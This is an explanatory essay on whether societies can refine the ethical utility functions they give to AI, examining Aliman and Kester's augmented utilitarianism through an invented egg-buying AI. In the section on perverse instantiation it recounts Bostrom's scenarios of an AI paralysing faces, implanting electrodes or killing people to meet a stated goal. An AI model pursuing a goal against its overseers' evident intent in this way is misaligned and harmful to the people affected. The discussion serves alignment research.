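# Can a society refine the ethical utility functions it gives to AI? Collective deliberation, science and technology as means of revision

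## What an ethical utility function is and what refining it could mean

An ethical utility function is a mathematical function that scores possible actions or outcomes by how ethically desirable they are, so that an AI system can choose among them. Some AI safety researchers want societies to write such functions explicitly and revise them regularly as opinions shift, knowledge grows and technology gives people better ways of judging. Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester, two researchers in the Netherlands, have developed this idea furthest. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), they also call the functions "ethical goal functions" and want society, or a body representing it, to write them with the help of science and technology. Their work is part of value alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that act according to human values.

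A function that people keep revising will change, but it is harder to say whether it will get better, partly because "better" can mean several things.

### Utility, expected utility and reward

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. The standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry but lugging the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. The chance of rain is 60 per cent. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

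$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella yields a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities change from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their ranking, so revising an ethical utility function can reverse what an AI does without changing anyone's view of which outcomes are better than which.

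Philosophers disagree about what the numbers measure. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today take it to be strength of preference, and the philosopher John Broome takes it to be objective betterness. The formula works the same way on all three readings, but they differ on what it means to revise a function. If utility is preference, a new function only records new preferences, but if utility is betterness, a function can be wrong even when everyone agrees with it.

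An ethical goal function usually has to combine several goals. Elands, Huizing, Kester and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO give the example of a self-driving car that must balance travel time, passenger comfort, environmental impact and road safety. Each goal has a weight, and the car picks the route and driving style with the best weighted total.

Animal suffering can go into such a function in the same way. Suppose a city lets an AI buy eggs for its school kitchens and gives it two goals, low cost and hen welfare. Eggs from caged hens score 10 for low cost and 2 for welfare, while free-range eggs score 6 and 8. With a weight of 0.8 on cost and 0.2 on welfare, the cage eggs total 8.4 and the free-range eggs 6.4, so the AI buys cage eggs. With both weights at 0.5, the totals are 6 and 7, so it buys free-range. The AI switches when the weight on welfare passes 0.4. Only the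 weights differ between the two cases, not the hens, the prices or the AI's ability.

Engineers who train AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, work with a close relative of the utility function. A reward scores one step at a time and the system tries to maximise the running total, whereas a utility can score a whole course of events at once. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a reward function of this step-by-step kind can express a set of preferences. The preferences must meet four classical conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

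- Any two prospects are comparable.
- Preferences never run in a circle.
- Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred.
- For any middling prospect, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.

The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues added, is that putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. If and only if all five conditions hold, there is a reward function for which the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, or $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$.

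In ethics, the comparability condition is the problematic one. Being indifferent between two things is different from having no view on how they compare, and many people have no view on how much hen suffering is worth one cheaper school lunch. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes this a central objection to utility functions, which put a single number on values that may have no common scale. A defender can answer that the city makes the trade-off anyway, because it must buy one kind of egg or the other. It does, but the purchase shows only whether the city's weight is above or below 0.4. The function needs an exact number, which will matter as soon as prices change.

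### Perverse instantiation

Aliman and Kester designed their framework around a problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programming languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer who wants an AI to promote it must define it all the way down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. If the programmer settles for a simpler goal, such as "make us smile", the AI could reach it by paralysing people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. An AI with the goal "make us happy" could plant electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI achieves the stated goal in a way that the people who stated it did not want.

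*Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, reports his view that a machine clever enough to do this would know what people had meant, but would still pursue smiles because that is the goal it was given. One participant in the discussion disagreed, arguing that a machine able to understand "make 10 paperclips" should equally understand an instruction to do it without killing people or upsetting the world. The participant has a point about comprehension, and a present-day language model asked to make someone smile will offer a joke. But Bostrom's argument is that a system can understand what people meant without pursuing it.

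Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, trace the problem to two faults. One is a badly chosen goal. Happiness is vague, and psychologists have richer measures of well-being, such as one that combines positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A person with a frozen face would be unlikely to score well on that measure. But a better goal doesn't remove the danger. An AI told to "make all people flourish" could kill everyone, leaving nobody who fails to flourish, or carry out a secret genocide that left only a few survivors, all flourishing and unaware of it. An AI told to reduce hens' suffering to zero could likewise have every hen killed.

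The other fault they find is that such a function scores only the end state and leaves out how the people who set the goal feel now about the way it is reached. They call this the "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment". Their remedy is to score the whole event, from starting point through action to result, as a particular person judges it.

A utility function that scores only end states reflects consequentialism, one of the three classical schools of ethics. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome, and deontologists judge it by whether it respects duties and rules. Virtue ethicists judge the character that the agent shows in acting. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) want the function to be able to include all of these considerations, as well as the viewpoint of the person judging. They call this framework augmented utilitarianism and insist that it is descriptive,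 because it models what a society values without prescribing what is right.

Nobody can score every possible event, as Aliman and Kester acknowledge, so the function will always be an approximation, and an AI may meet a case that no one thought to ask about. This is a good reason to keep revising the function, but Bostrom's examples show that revision can only correct mistakes that leave people alive and able to revise.

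### Where the proposal came from

The idea started in engineering. Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018), in *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, observed that no one can write a procedure for every situation an autonomous machine might face, because there are too many combinations of states and actions. They proposed that people instead give machines goal functions that cover rules, norms, constraints and moral values, and specify the utility of every possible outcome.

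Elands and colleagues then applied this to military systems. The legislature would specify the ethical part of the function and the commander would add the mission's goals. They saw a practical advantage in separating a system's goals from the code that works out how to achieve them. When a manufacturer builds the goals into that code, nobody can easily change them after deployment, and outsiders can't inspect them. They also held that the ethical part needs continuous updating as society and technology develop. Aliman and Kester made that updating central in *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*. They describe a socio-technological feedback loop in which society sets the function, an AI acts on it, people judge the results and society revises the function. They think the loop could improve the society's ethics as well as the machine's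 behaviour.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued for giving AI systems utility functions, and he discussed systems that adapt to the values of an evolving humanity. He wanted AI to evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, which makes it harder for an AI to score well by altering the people who judge it. But he thought people could not adequately describe their values in any set of rules, and concluded that AI should learn them statistically. Aliman and Kester prefer to write the function down, drawing on what psychology and neuroscience have found about moral judgement.

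Practice has so far been closer to Hibbard's approach. Most deployed language models have no explicit ethical utility function; their developers shape them with human feedback and written documents about values. Training on human feedback does involve something like a utility function because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, it assumes that a reward or utility function can represent people's preferences. But training infers that function from examples, and no legislature sees it.

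Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its constitution for them in *Claude's new constitution* as a crucial part of training that directly shapes their behaviour. The constitution is used to generate synthetic training data and rank the model's responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Its writers expect it to evolve, Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes the Model Spec as evolving, with a process for changing individual elements in response to deployment and public feedback.

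Both kinds of system can be revised. A city that has come to care more about hens can raise a weight in the egg-buying AI from 0.2 to 0.5. For a language model, the developer would rewrite a passage about animals and train the model on the new text. This change is harder to check, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. In both cases, somebody still has to judge whether the new values are better than the old ones.

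### Three meanings of "refining"

Suppose the city's residents would, on average, give hen welfare a weight of 0.2 in 2030 and 0.5 in 2040, and the city updates the function to match. In what sense is the new function a refinement of the old one?

It has certainly tracked opinion, meaning that the function agrees with what people currently think. Good surveys could show whether the city meets this standard. Tracking has some value, because an AI that went on buying cage eggs in 2040 would be acting on values its own society had dropped.

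The update may also have corrected a mistake by people's own standards. Perhaps residents in 2030 already thought it wrong to cause pain for small savings, and gave hens a low weight only because they believed that hens in cages feel very little. Once they learned otherwise, they raised the weight to fit that principle. Someone who demands protection for dogs and finds no reason to deny it to pigs is in a similar position. In both cases, a fact or an inconsistency makes the earlier judgement an error by the standards of the people who made it.

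Moral improvement is a stronger claim. It means that the weight the function gives to the suffering of hens has moved closer to what that suffering merits, whatever the residents believe. This requires a standard independent of current opinion, and philosophers dispute whether one exists and how anyone would recognise it.

Aliman and Kester's writings contain all three ideas. They describe tracking when they compare the regular updates to votes in a democracy, and they seek correction when they propose to counteract the biases that distort people's predictions of how they will experience future events. The "dynamical ethical enhancement" they expect from the same process sounds like moral improvement. *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, by Aliman, Kester and colleagues, also suggests moral improvement when it describes goal functions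 as "ideally encoding what humans should want". A framework that declines to say what is right can easily support the comparison with voting, but it has much more trouble supporting a claim about what humans should want.

Success at tracking can't establish moral improvement. Suppose the function gives hen welfare a weight of *f*, residents give it *w*, and it merits *m*. Tracking closes the gap between *f* and *w*, while moral improvement closes the gap between *f* and *m*. If tracking is perfect, *f* equals *w*, so the function is as far from *m* as the society is. If *m* is 0.6, the function improved between 2030 and 2040, going from 0.4 off to 0.1 off. If residents had instead started at 0.5 and slid to 0.2, the tracking would have been just as perfect but the function would have become worse, and an auditor with only the tracking record would rate both histories the same.

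The inference fails even if, as a relativist might argue, *m* does not exist apart from prevailing opinion. If the merited weight in any year is simply the weight residents give in that year, then the function was exactly right in both 2030 and 2040, so it did not improve.

A further premise could connect the two, namely that opinion itself tends to move towards *m* because people learn more or reason better together. This may well be true in the case of animals, but it needs its own evidence, and a long run of accurate updates provides none.

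Correction comes closer because it removes errors, but it only applies the standards people already have. A resident who knows every fact about hens and reasons consistently, but doesn't care about hens, has no mistake to correct in this sense. Expected utility theory doesn't rule out this indifference either because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. An AI that maximises expected utility with a weight of 0.2 is exactly as rational as one that does so with a weight of 0.5.

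The example of the hens also shows a gap in how Aliman and Kester would test a function once it is in use. They suggest checking it against its measured effect on society's well-being, by which they mean human well-being, or against people's satisfaction with the AI. A change that spared millions of hens would count only to the extent that it made people feel better.

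## How augmented utilitarianism writes and revises the function

Human reactions also supply the scores inside the function, because of the form that Aliman and Kester give it.

### From outcomes to judged events

A classical utilitarian function has the form $U(s')$, where $s'$ is the state of the world after an action. Aliman and Kester instead use $U_x(s, a, s')$, where $s$ is the state before the action, $a$ is the action and $x$ is the perceiver, the person whose judgement supplies the score.

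Suppose the city's egg suppliers agree to give up cages. They could move their 50,000 caged hens into free-range barns, or gas them and stock the barns with 50,000 young birds. Either way the year ends with 50,000 free-range hens and no cages, so $U(s')$ gives both plans the same score, say 9. A resident who considers both plans from start to finish might give the move a 9 and the gassing a 2.

Engineers who work with reinforcement learning use both forms and usually pick whichever suits the task. Aliman and Kester hold that this choice isn't available for ethical functions in critical applications, because a function that evaluates only outcomes could be dangerous.

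A defender of the simpler form could answer that an outcome can include its own history. If $s'$ is "50,000 free-range hens, after the farms gassed 50,000 others", then $U(s')$ can also give the two plans different values. Philosophers call this move consequentialising, and Aliman and Kester deny that they are attempting it. The answer is mathematically correct, since anyone can rewrite a function of $s$, $a$ and $s'$ as a function of a longer description of the outcome. In practice, the longer form helps by making the writer of the function record the starting point and the action, which are otherwise easy to forget. The subscript $x$ makes a bigger difference, because a description of the hens, however long, doesn't settle whose reaction to them should supply the number.

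In *Requisite Variety*, Aliman and Kester break that reaction down as follows:

$$U_x(s,a,s') = v_x\big(m_x((s,a,s'),\,B_x,\,P_x,\,E_x)\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $(s,a,s')$ | The event, from starting state through action to result | The farms gas the caged hens and restock |
| $B_x$ | Signals from inside the perceiver's body | A tightening stomach |
| $P_x$ | The perceiver's past experience and knowledge | A childhood on a poultry farm |
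| $E_x$ | What the perceiver's senses take in from the surroundings | A film of the barn, in a quiet room |
| $m_x$ | The mental state that all of these produce together | Revulsion |
| $v_x$ | The rule that turns the mental state into a number | Revulsion becomes a 2 |

Aliman and Kester specify little about $v_x$, requiring only that it be scientifically determined and that the perceiver choose it. Two residents who feel exactly the same revulsion could therefore report a 2 and a 5, and the equation doesn't determine which number is right. This does little harm while each resident's function is used separately, but it becomes a serious problem once a city adds the numbers up.

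They call the formula naive and simplified. Bodies, memories and surroundings change all the time, so a stricter version, $U_x((s,a,s'),t)$, would also include the time $t$. They treat bodies, memories and surroundings as constant while a person is scoring and rely on regular updates to account for later changes.

Aliman and Kester base their case for including the body in the function on neuroscience, especially the work of Lisa Feldman Barrett. On her account, the brain's core task is to anticipate what the body will need, and it builds every mental state, including moral judgements, out of bodily sensations, sensory input and past experience. On this view, there is no separate moral faculty, and every judgement involves feeling. Aliman and Kester conclude that a function with no variables for feeling would misrepresent what people find acceptable.

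That is a good argument for $B_x$ if the aim is to predict people's judgements. But the formula treats all its inputs alike, whether or not they are reasons for the judgement. A resident might lower their score for the gassing from 2 to 1 after a sleepless night, or after learning that the hens were conscious for longer than the farms had admitted. Most people would call only the new fact a reason for the lower score.

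### Dyadic morality and requisite variety

The longer formula is based on dyadic morality, a psychological theory from Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. It holds that people judge an act by comparing it with a rough mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable "patient" (the one acted on). The better the act fits the template, the more immoral it seems. In one of their studies, the time people took to call an act immoral predicted the time they took to call it harmful. This fits the theory, but the correlation can't show that people perceive harm first and condemn the act because of it.

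Culture partly determines who fits the template. A resident who believes that hens barely feel anything does not see a caged hen as a vulnerable patient, and so sees little wrong with caging it.

This template includes an agent, an action and a patient, whereas each of the classical schools of ethics concentrates on one part of the event. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester add the perceiver and treat these four elements as the minimum that a function must be able to describe. They also draw on a rival theory in which people can build moral judgements from things other than harm, so their approach doesn't depend on harm explaining all of morality. A function that scores only the damage could not reproduce the results of research they cite, in which people considered a crash involving a self-driving car more severe than a similar crash with a human at the wheel, whatever the cause.

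It is not clear that a utility function should reproduce the public's extra penalty for crashes by machines, because an AI that adopted it might hand control to a human who crashes more often. Aliman and Kester recognise that what people think they ought to do can differ from what they want an AI to do, and they warn that people's perceptions of other minds can distort their moral judgements. But they need a way to tell a distortion from a value. A purely descriptive framework can't supply one, because the penalty for machines and the concern for hens both appear in the data as things people feel.

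The case for a rich function also rests on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A goalkeeper who can dive only to the left will concede most of the shots that go right. A related theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Aliman and Kester infer that a function meant to keep an AI within people's moral intuitions has to model those intuitions and match their variety.

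They present this as a security problem, in which an attacker who knows what people abhor searches for an event that the function still scores highly. If the city's function contained only the price of eggs and the floor space per hen, a supplier could win the contract with cheap eggs from roomy barns where workers cut the hens' beaks without anaesthetic. The function would have no variable for the cutting, so it would not lower the supplier's score. If the city added one, the supplier could look for something else the function omits.

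Ashby's law sets only a minimum. It doesn't determine which distinctions matter or how much weight they deserve. An AI whose function includes a variable for beak-cutting but gives it a weight of zero will still buy the eggs. More variables also take more computing power, so Aliman and Kester look for the smallest set of elements that can express the moral frameworks a society might choose.

*Requisite Variety* also recommends making the disturbances less varied, which would make the controller's job easier. Aliman and Kester imagine a stable society in which everyone enjoys a high level of well-being. They expect people's moral judgements to grow more alike there as their experiences and surroundings do. They suggest giving the AI a high-level goal of promoting the well-being of human patients, in the hope that this society becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. The function would then fit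 people better partly because the people had changed. But people in such a society could easily agree to ignore hens, and a goal that mentions only human patients would not prevent this.

### The perspectival fallacy

The perspectival fallacy occurs when a utility function omits how the people scoring an event perceive it. Aliman and Kester's fullest example comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

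Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. In a thought experiment, population A has 10 billion people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100, and population Z has 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 2. A adds up to 1,000 billion and Z to 20,000 billion, so total utilitarianism ranks Z higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

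Aliman and Kester point out that "repugnant" describes how people today feel when they imagine the world becoming like Z, and that the total utilitarian formula doesn't include that feeling. To people already living in a world like Z, a policy leading to A might be the repugnant one, because it could mean that nearly all of the population dies out or is killed.

This is a fair point about where to start, but it doesn't show that the detached formula rests on a fallacy. Total utilitarians deliberately leave out present feelings because people can feel comfortable with something terrible. The city's residents felt fairly comfortable with cages in 2030, so a function built from their mental states would have given cages a decent score. The people who would live in A or Z also don't score anything, since the perceivers all belong to the society writing the function.

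The remedy works on the cases that inspired it. Anyone who watched a secret genocide from beginning to end would score it very low, even if the survivors were flourishing. But the AI can avoid such an event only if someone has scored it, or one similar enough for the function to generalise from.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations from better to worse can satisfy every condition on a short list, although each condition looks very hard to give up. A simpler argument of the same family shows where the trouble comes from. It needs one more population, A+, in which the 10 billion people of A are slightly better off, at 101 each, and another 9,990 billion people live at 1. Three judgements then seem reasonable:

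- A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
- Z is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, all at 2, whereas A+ has an average of 1.1 and enormous inequality.
- A is better than Z, because the alternative is the Repugnant Conclusion.

These judgements form a cycle, so no ranking can contain all of them. Arrhenius derives his contradiction from weaker conditions, so it is harder to avoid by rejecting one of them.

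Aliman and Kester don't dispute the proof. In the paper on preemptive simulations, they claim only that such theorems are no argument against the feasibility of ethical goal functions. That much is true, because a function can violate one of the conditions. But in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, they go further and hold that the theorem doesn't apply to rankings that take account of the mental states of the people who make them.

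To test this, take one resident on one day, and one population policy that starts from today's world and could turn out as A, A+ or Z. The perceiver, the time, the starting state $s_0$ and the action $a_0$ are now all constant, and only the outcome varies:

$$V(s') = U_x(s_0, a_0, s')$$

The resident's function $V$ gives each of the three populations a number, so if $V(A+)$ is greater than $V(A)$ and $V(Z)$ is greater than $V(A+)$, then $V(Z)$ is greater than $V(A)$. So $V$ ranks the populations and must break at least one of the three judgements. If it covers all the populations used in Arrhenius's proof, it must also break at least one of his conditions. The mental-state formula produces many rankings, one for each combination of perceiver, time, start and action, and the theorem applies to every one. Aliman and Kester themselves note that the theorem applies to non-consequentialist theories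 such as deontology, so taking actions into account can't avoid it.

The formula lets someone in a world like A rank A above Z, and someone in a world like Z rank Z above A, without contradiction. This explains the reversal in Aliman and Kester's example, but Arrhenius's conflict arises within a single ranking.

Aliman and Kester could better defend augmented utilitarianism by saying that it is descriptive, so it only has to record which condition a given perceiver is willing to drop, not satisfy every condition that philosophers find attractive. However, $U(s')$ can drop a condition too, as total utilitarianism does when it accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. Many people also hold all three judgements when they consider the pairs one at a time. Asking them for numbers discards one of the judgements without their deciding which. Aliman and Kester want a function that doesn't violate people's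 moral intuitions, but no such function exists for these people. Next year's update may change which intuition the function violates, but it won't remove the conflict.

None of this matters much for a self-driving car, which will never choose between A and Z. It could matter for the egg-buying AI, because the same circle arises among hens if the city can support either a few farms where hens live very well or a huge number where their lives are barely worth living.

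### Uncertain and partial orderings

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley drew a different lesson from these theorems. He argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) that an AI "should not have a utility function". According to Aliman and Kester, he proposed that the AI either have a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others, or spread its confidence over several complete rankings.

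The three populations show what the spreading achieves. Each of these rankings breaks exactly one of the three judgements:

| Ranking, best to worst | Judgement it breaks |
|---|---|
| Z, A+, A | A is better than Z |
| A, Z, A+ | A+ is better than A |
| A+, A, Z | Z is better than A+ |

If an AI gives each of the three rankings a probability of one third, each judgement is true in two of them and is therefore probably correct. No single ranking could make all three judgements true. But this still doesn't determine which population the AI should pick, because for each one, another is probably better.

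Aliman and Kester object to leaving a deployed AI to resolve moral uncertainty. People sometimes have good reason to act against the moral view they think most likely, for instance to test it, so probabilities over moral views don't settle how to act. People in a dilemma can also come up with an option nobody had listed, which Aliman and Kester thought the AI of 2022 could not do. And a machine that settles moral uncertainty by effectively throwing dice makes it harder to hold anyone accountable and leaves the public out. If a high-stakes case does require throwing dice, Aliman and Kester recommend that a person do it.

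Aliman and Kester's argument about inventing options depends on the limits of AI in 2022 and has weakened the most since then. Their strongest argument is about accountability, because it holds however inventive the machine is, but it applies only to an AI that resolves the uncertainty by itself. An AI with a partial ordering can stop and ask when it reaches a pair that the ordering leaves unranked. Aliman and Kester count this design among those acceptable for large-scale use, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

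In practice, the cases differ in how much time the AI has. An AI that buys eggs can wait a week for the city council to answer, but a car with half a second to brake can't ask anybody, so somebody has to settle its open pairs in advance. Whoever does that for a circle of judgements like the one above must give up an intuition.

### One turn of the feedback loop

*Moral programming* assigns each part of the socio-technological feedback loop to somebody. For the egg-buying AI, one turn would go roughly like this:

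1. The legislature passes laws that limit what such a system may do. Within those limits the city writes the function, choosing which considerations count and how much.
2. A manufacturer builds the system, tests its safety and security before release, and goes on testing it for as long as it is in use.
3. The AI buys eggs. It also reports counterfactuals for selected decisions, such as that it would have bought free-range eggs if they had cost 5 per cent less.
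4. Residents and officials judge the purchases and the explanations. Auditors and courts can use the stored counterfactuals if a dispute arises.
5. The city revises the weights, or the legislature revises the law, and the AI goes back to buying eggs with the new function.

Aliman and Kester compare the updates to votes, assuming that regular intervals would be enough to catch relevant changes in moral opinion. The comparison fits because the function stays frozen between updates while the perceivers keep changing. But elections also show the limits of a fixed calendar. A government that makes a bad mistake in its first month can respond to the outcry and change course before the next vote, whereas an AI that maximises a frozen function will carry on until someone intervenes.

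Aliman and Kester illustrate this problem of speed with an example from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. The owner of an automated bottle factory tells it to maximise production, and goes bankrupt with a stock of unsold bottles before learning that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have understood the warning but got it too late. Aliman and Kester worry that central regulation could add further delays.

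They suggest monitoring people's physiological arousal and having them rate how pleasant or unpleasant they feel, so that an AI could use live bodily signals as a further input to the function. They concede that this would be costly and would create risks to privacy and security. Monitoring would also make the function follow passing moods more closely than any election does. The owner of the bottle factory would probably have felt fine for most of those six months, so the signals would have given no warning.

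Later work divides the loop more finely. Gros, Kester and colleagues, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), describe four connected loops for self-driving cars:

- **Governance** keeps the rules for the car's behaviour within legal and moral limits, and lets those limits adapt as expectations change.
- **Design** turns what the public wants into specific rules of behaviour.
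- **Development** builds the system to those specifications and checks that it complies with them.
- **Operation** manages the car's dealings with people on the road, adjusts it to particular settings and sends what it learns back to the other loops.

Gros and colleagues derived a first set of weights from a choice experiment with students and present the loop as their next step. They plan to show people a car's simulated decisions and the reasons for them, including which considerations took priority. If people keep disagreeing with how the car treats legality, for example, the researchers would let the considerations interact or add new ones.

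The function is revised when participants disagree with it, so the loop tracks opinion and can't detect an error that the participants share. For example, Gros and colleagues' attribute scheme puts harm to animals under "environmental harm", next to damage to property. If participants find that classification natural, they won't object to it, and it will stay the same however many times the loop runs.

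Aliman and Kester expect more than tracking from the loop, and in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* they describe a framework that "augments itself". Better AI would predict the results of actions more accurately, better science would supply better measures of what society wants, and society might even replace its final goal after seeing how the old one worked out. Better predictions would be a refinement by a clear standard, because a forecast of how many hens will die in a barn fire can be checked against the outcome. Replacing the goal is harder to assess. If the city drops "cheap and humane eggs" in favour of "no eggs at all", the new policy will score badly by the old goal and well by the new one.

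### Separating goals from problem-solving

The loop relies on separating a system's goals from its problem-solving, as Elands and colleagues wanted. Aliman and colleagues call this "orthogonality-based disentanglement", where "orthogonal" means that two things can vary independently. This separation also makes the city responsible if the AI buys cage eggs because the city gave hen welfare a weight of 0.2, and the manufacturer responsible if the AI misreads a label.

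The name recalls Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Aliman and Kester need only the much weaker claim that at least one kind of AI system allows the separation, because society can then insist on that kind.

At least one kind of AI, the model-based planner, has a separate goal function. A world model predicts the results of each possible action, the goal function scores the predictions, and the planner picks the action with the best score. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an online essay, calls this design fully factored because engineers can swap any part and keep the others. If the egg-buying AI worked this way, the city could raise the weight on welfare and get different eggs by the next day.

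The essay adds that current learning systems are not always so well factored, and gives model-free reinforcement learning as an example. Such a system learns directly which actions tend to earn reward. After training, it selects actions without using the reward function, so editing that function doesn't change its behavior until engineers retrain it.

Language models have the same difficulty. Training puts a model's knowledge of egg farming and its attitude to hens into the same numerical parameters, and no single parameter sets the weight it gives to hen welfare. Developers can separate goals from skills during training, by writing a different document about values or rewarding different answers. In the finished model the two are mixed, and retraining for one value can disturb other behaviour. A written instruction to care more about hens works without retraining, but it separates goals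 from skills only partly, because the model interprets the instruction using the same network that holds its existing attitudes.

Kester's own publications reflect this uncertainty. *Moral programming* lists deep-learning systems, which learn from examples using many-layered neural networks, among the existing kinds of AI that allow the separation. Two years later, he and Gros, with two colleagues, argued in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024) that purely deep-learning cars lack an explicit ethical goal function, so people can't properly update the values in their decisions. Even removing a bad example from the training data is difficult, because the network has already blended it with everything else. The two positions are compatible if the earlier one is about training, because deep-learning systems do need a goal function then to measure their errors and guide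 the learning, as they note in the 2024 paper.

Their hybrid solution uses neural networks to recognise objects and predict movements, and a separate layer of explicit rules and models to plan the route and apply the ethical function. An egg-buying AI could likewise use a language model to read farm reports and estimate how the hens are doing, and a short formula to choose the eggs.

The city would get its adjustable weight back, but the formula would depend on the language model's estimates. In the original example, equal weights led the AI to buy free-range eggs, because cage eggs scored only 2 for hen welfare. If the language model rates cage eggs at 6 for welfare instead, the totals become 8 for cage eggs and 7 for free-range, and the AI buys cage eggs. The city would have to raise the weight on welfare above two thirds to get free-range eggs again. Aliman and Kester warn that an attacker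 could fool an AI's perception in this way even when its ethical function is sound. The same could happen without an attacker if the model had learned from farm reports that egg producers wrote. The manufacturer would then have decided what the schools eat, though it was supposed to answer only for competence.

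## How a society's values are measured

The egg example used invented weights. A real city would have to get them from its residents, and it couldn't ask for them directly, because hardly anyone knows whether they give hen welfare a weight of 0.2 or 0.3. But residents can still say which of two boxes of eggs a school should buy, and a statistician can infer the weights from enough choices of this kind.

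This method is called discrete choice modelling. Gros and colleagues used it to estimate an ethical goal function for self-driving cars, which they say is the first derived from data. Their experiment directly tests whether a society can supply the numbers that augmented utilitarianism requires.

### From choices to weights

The method assumes that every option has a score, $V$, which is the sum of the weights of its features. People usually choose the option with the higher score, but not always, because they get distracted or care about things that the survey leaves out. In the logit model, a widely used version, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

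$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}$$

If there is no gap, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 raises it to 73 per cent and a gap of 2 to 88 per cent.

Suppose that 73 per cent of residents choose free-range eggs when they cost 10 cents more than cage eggs, and 50 per cent do so when they cost 30 cents more. The difference in utility between the two kinds of eggs is 1 point at the lower price and 0 at the higher one, so each extra cent reduces it by 0.05 points. Price aside, free-range eggs must then be worth 1.5 points, or 30 cents, more than cage eggs. Real surveys vary several features at once, and a computer searches for the weights that make people's actual choices most probable.

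The size of the weights also depends on how erratically people choose. If the same residents answered more carelessly, their choices would move towards 50–50 and every weight would shrink, even though they cared about hens as much as before.

### The experiment on self-driving cars

Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a university campus, most of them Dutch students aged 18 to 24, and discarded the data of two after attention checks. Each participant made 24 choices, drawn from a pool of 30 scenarios. Each scenario described an unavoidable dilemma in which a car could do one of two things or take no action.

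The descriptions covered six attributes. In an earlier study, *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) had asked 100 people to rate the relevance of 11 attributes, taken largely from medical ethics, and to suggest others. Five of the six came from the attributes that participants in such studies had rated most relevant, and participants had suggested the sixth, environmental harm.

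The researchers estimated separate weights for severe accidents, which involve a serious injury or a death, and for milder ones. These are the weights for severe accidents:

| Attribute | Levels and their weights |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury 0.45; death −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | Moderate distress −0.99; severe trauma −1.54 |
| Responsibility of the person harmed | Full 0; partial −1.40; none −1.89; victim of outside factors, such as a push, −1.47 |
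| Age of the person harmed ("fair innings") | Over 80 0; 50–70 −0.33; 20–49 −1.77; child −1.30 |
| Legality of the car's action | Legal 0; minor infraction −1.71; moderate −1.24; severe −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal 0; low 0.49; moderate −0.41; high −0.60 |

Before using any of these weights, the car checks whether each option would cause severe physical harm. If one option would cause a severe injury or death and the other at most a minor injury, the car takes the milder option, whatever else is at stake. It compares scores only when both options would cause severe harm or neither would.

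The rule is the most powerful part of the function but has the least evidence behind it. It came from a small pilot study in which physical harm dominated people's decisions. The main experiment never tested it, because no scenario made participants choose between a severe harm and a mild one. Gros and colleagues expected participants to always avoid the severe harm, which would have hidden their views on everything else. They were probably right about most cases, and every participant later said that a car should always take physical harm into account. But participants could want that without wanting physical harm to override everything else.

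### A death against an injury

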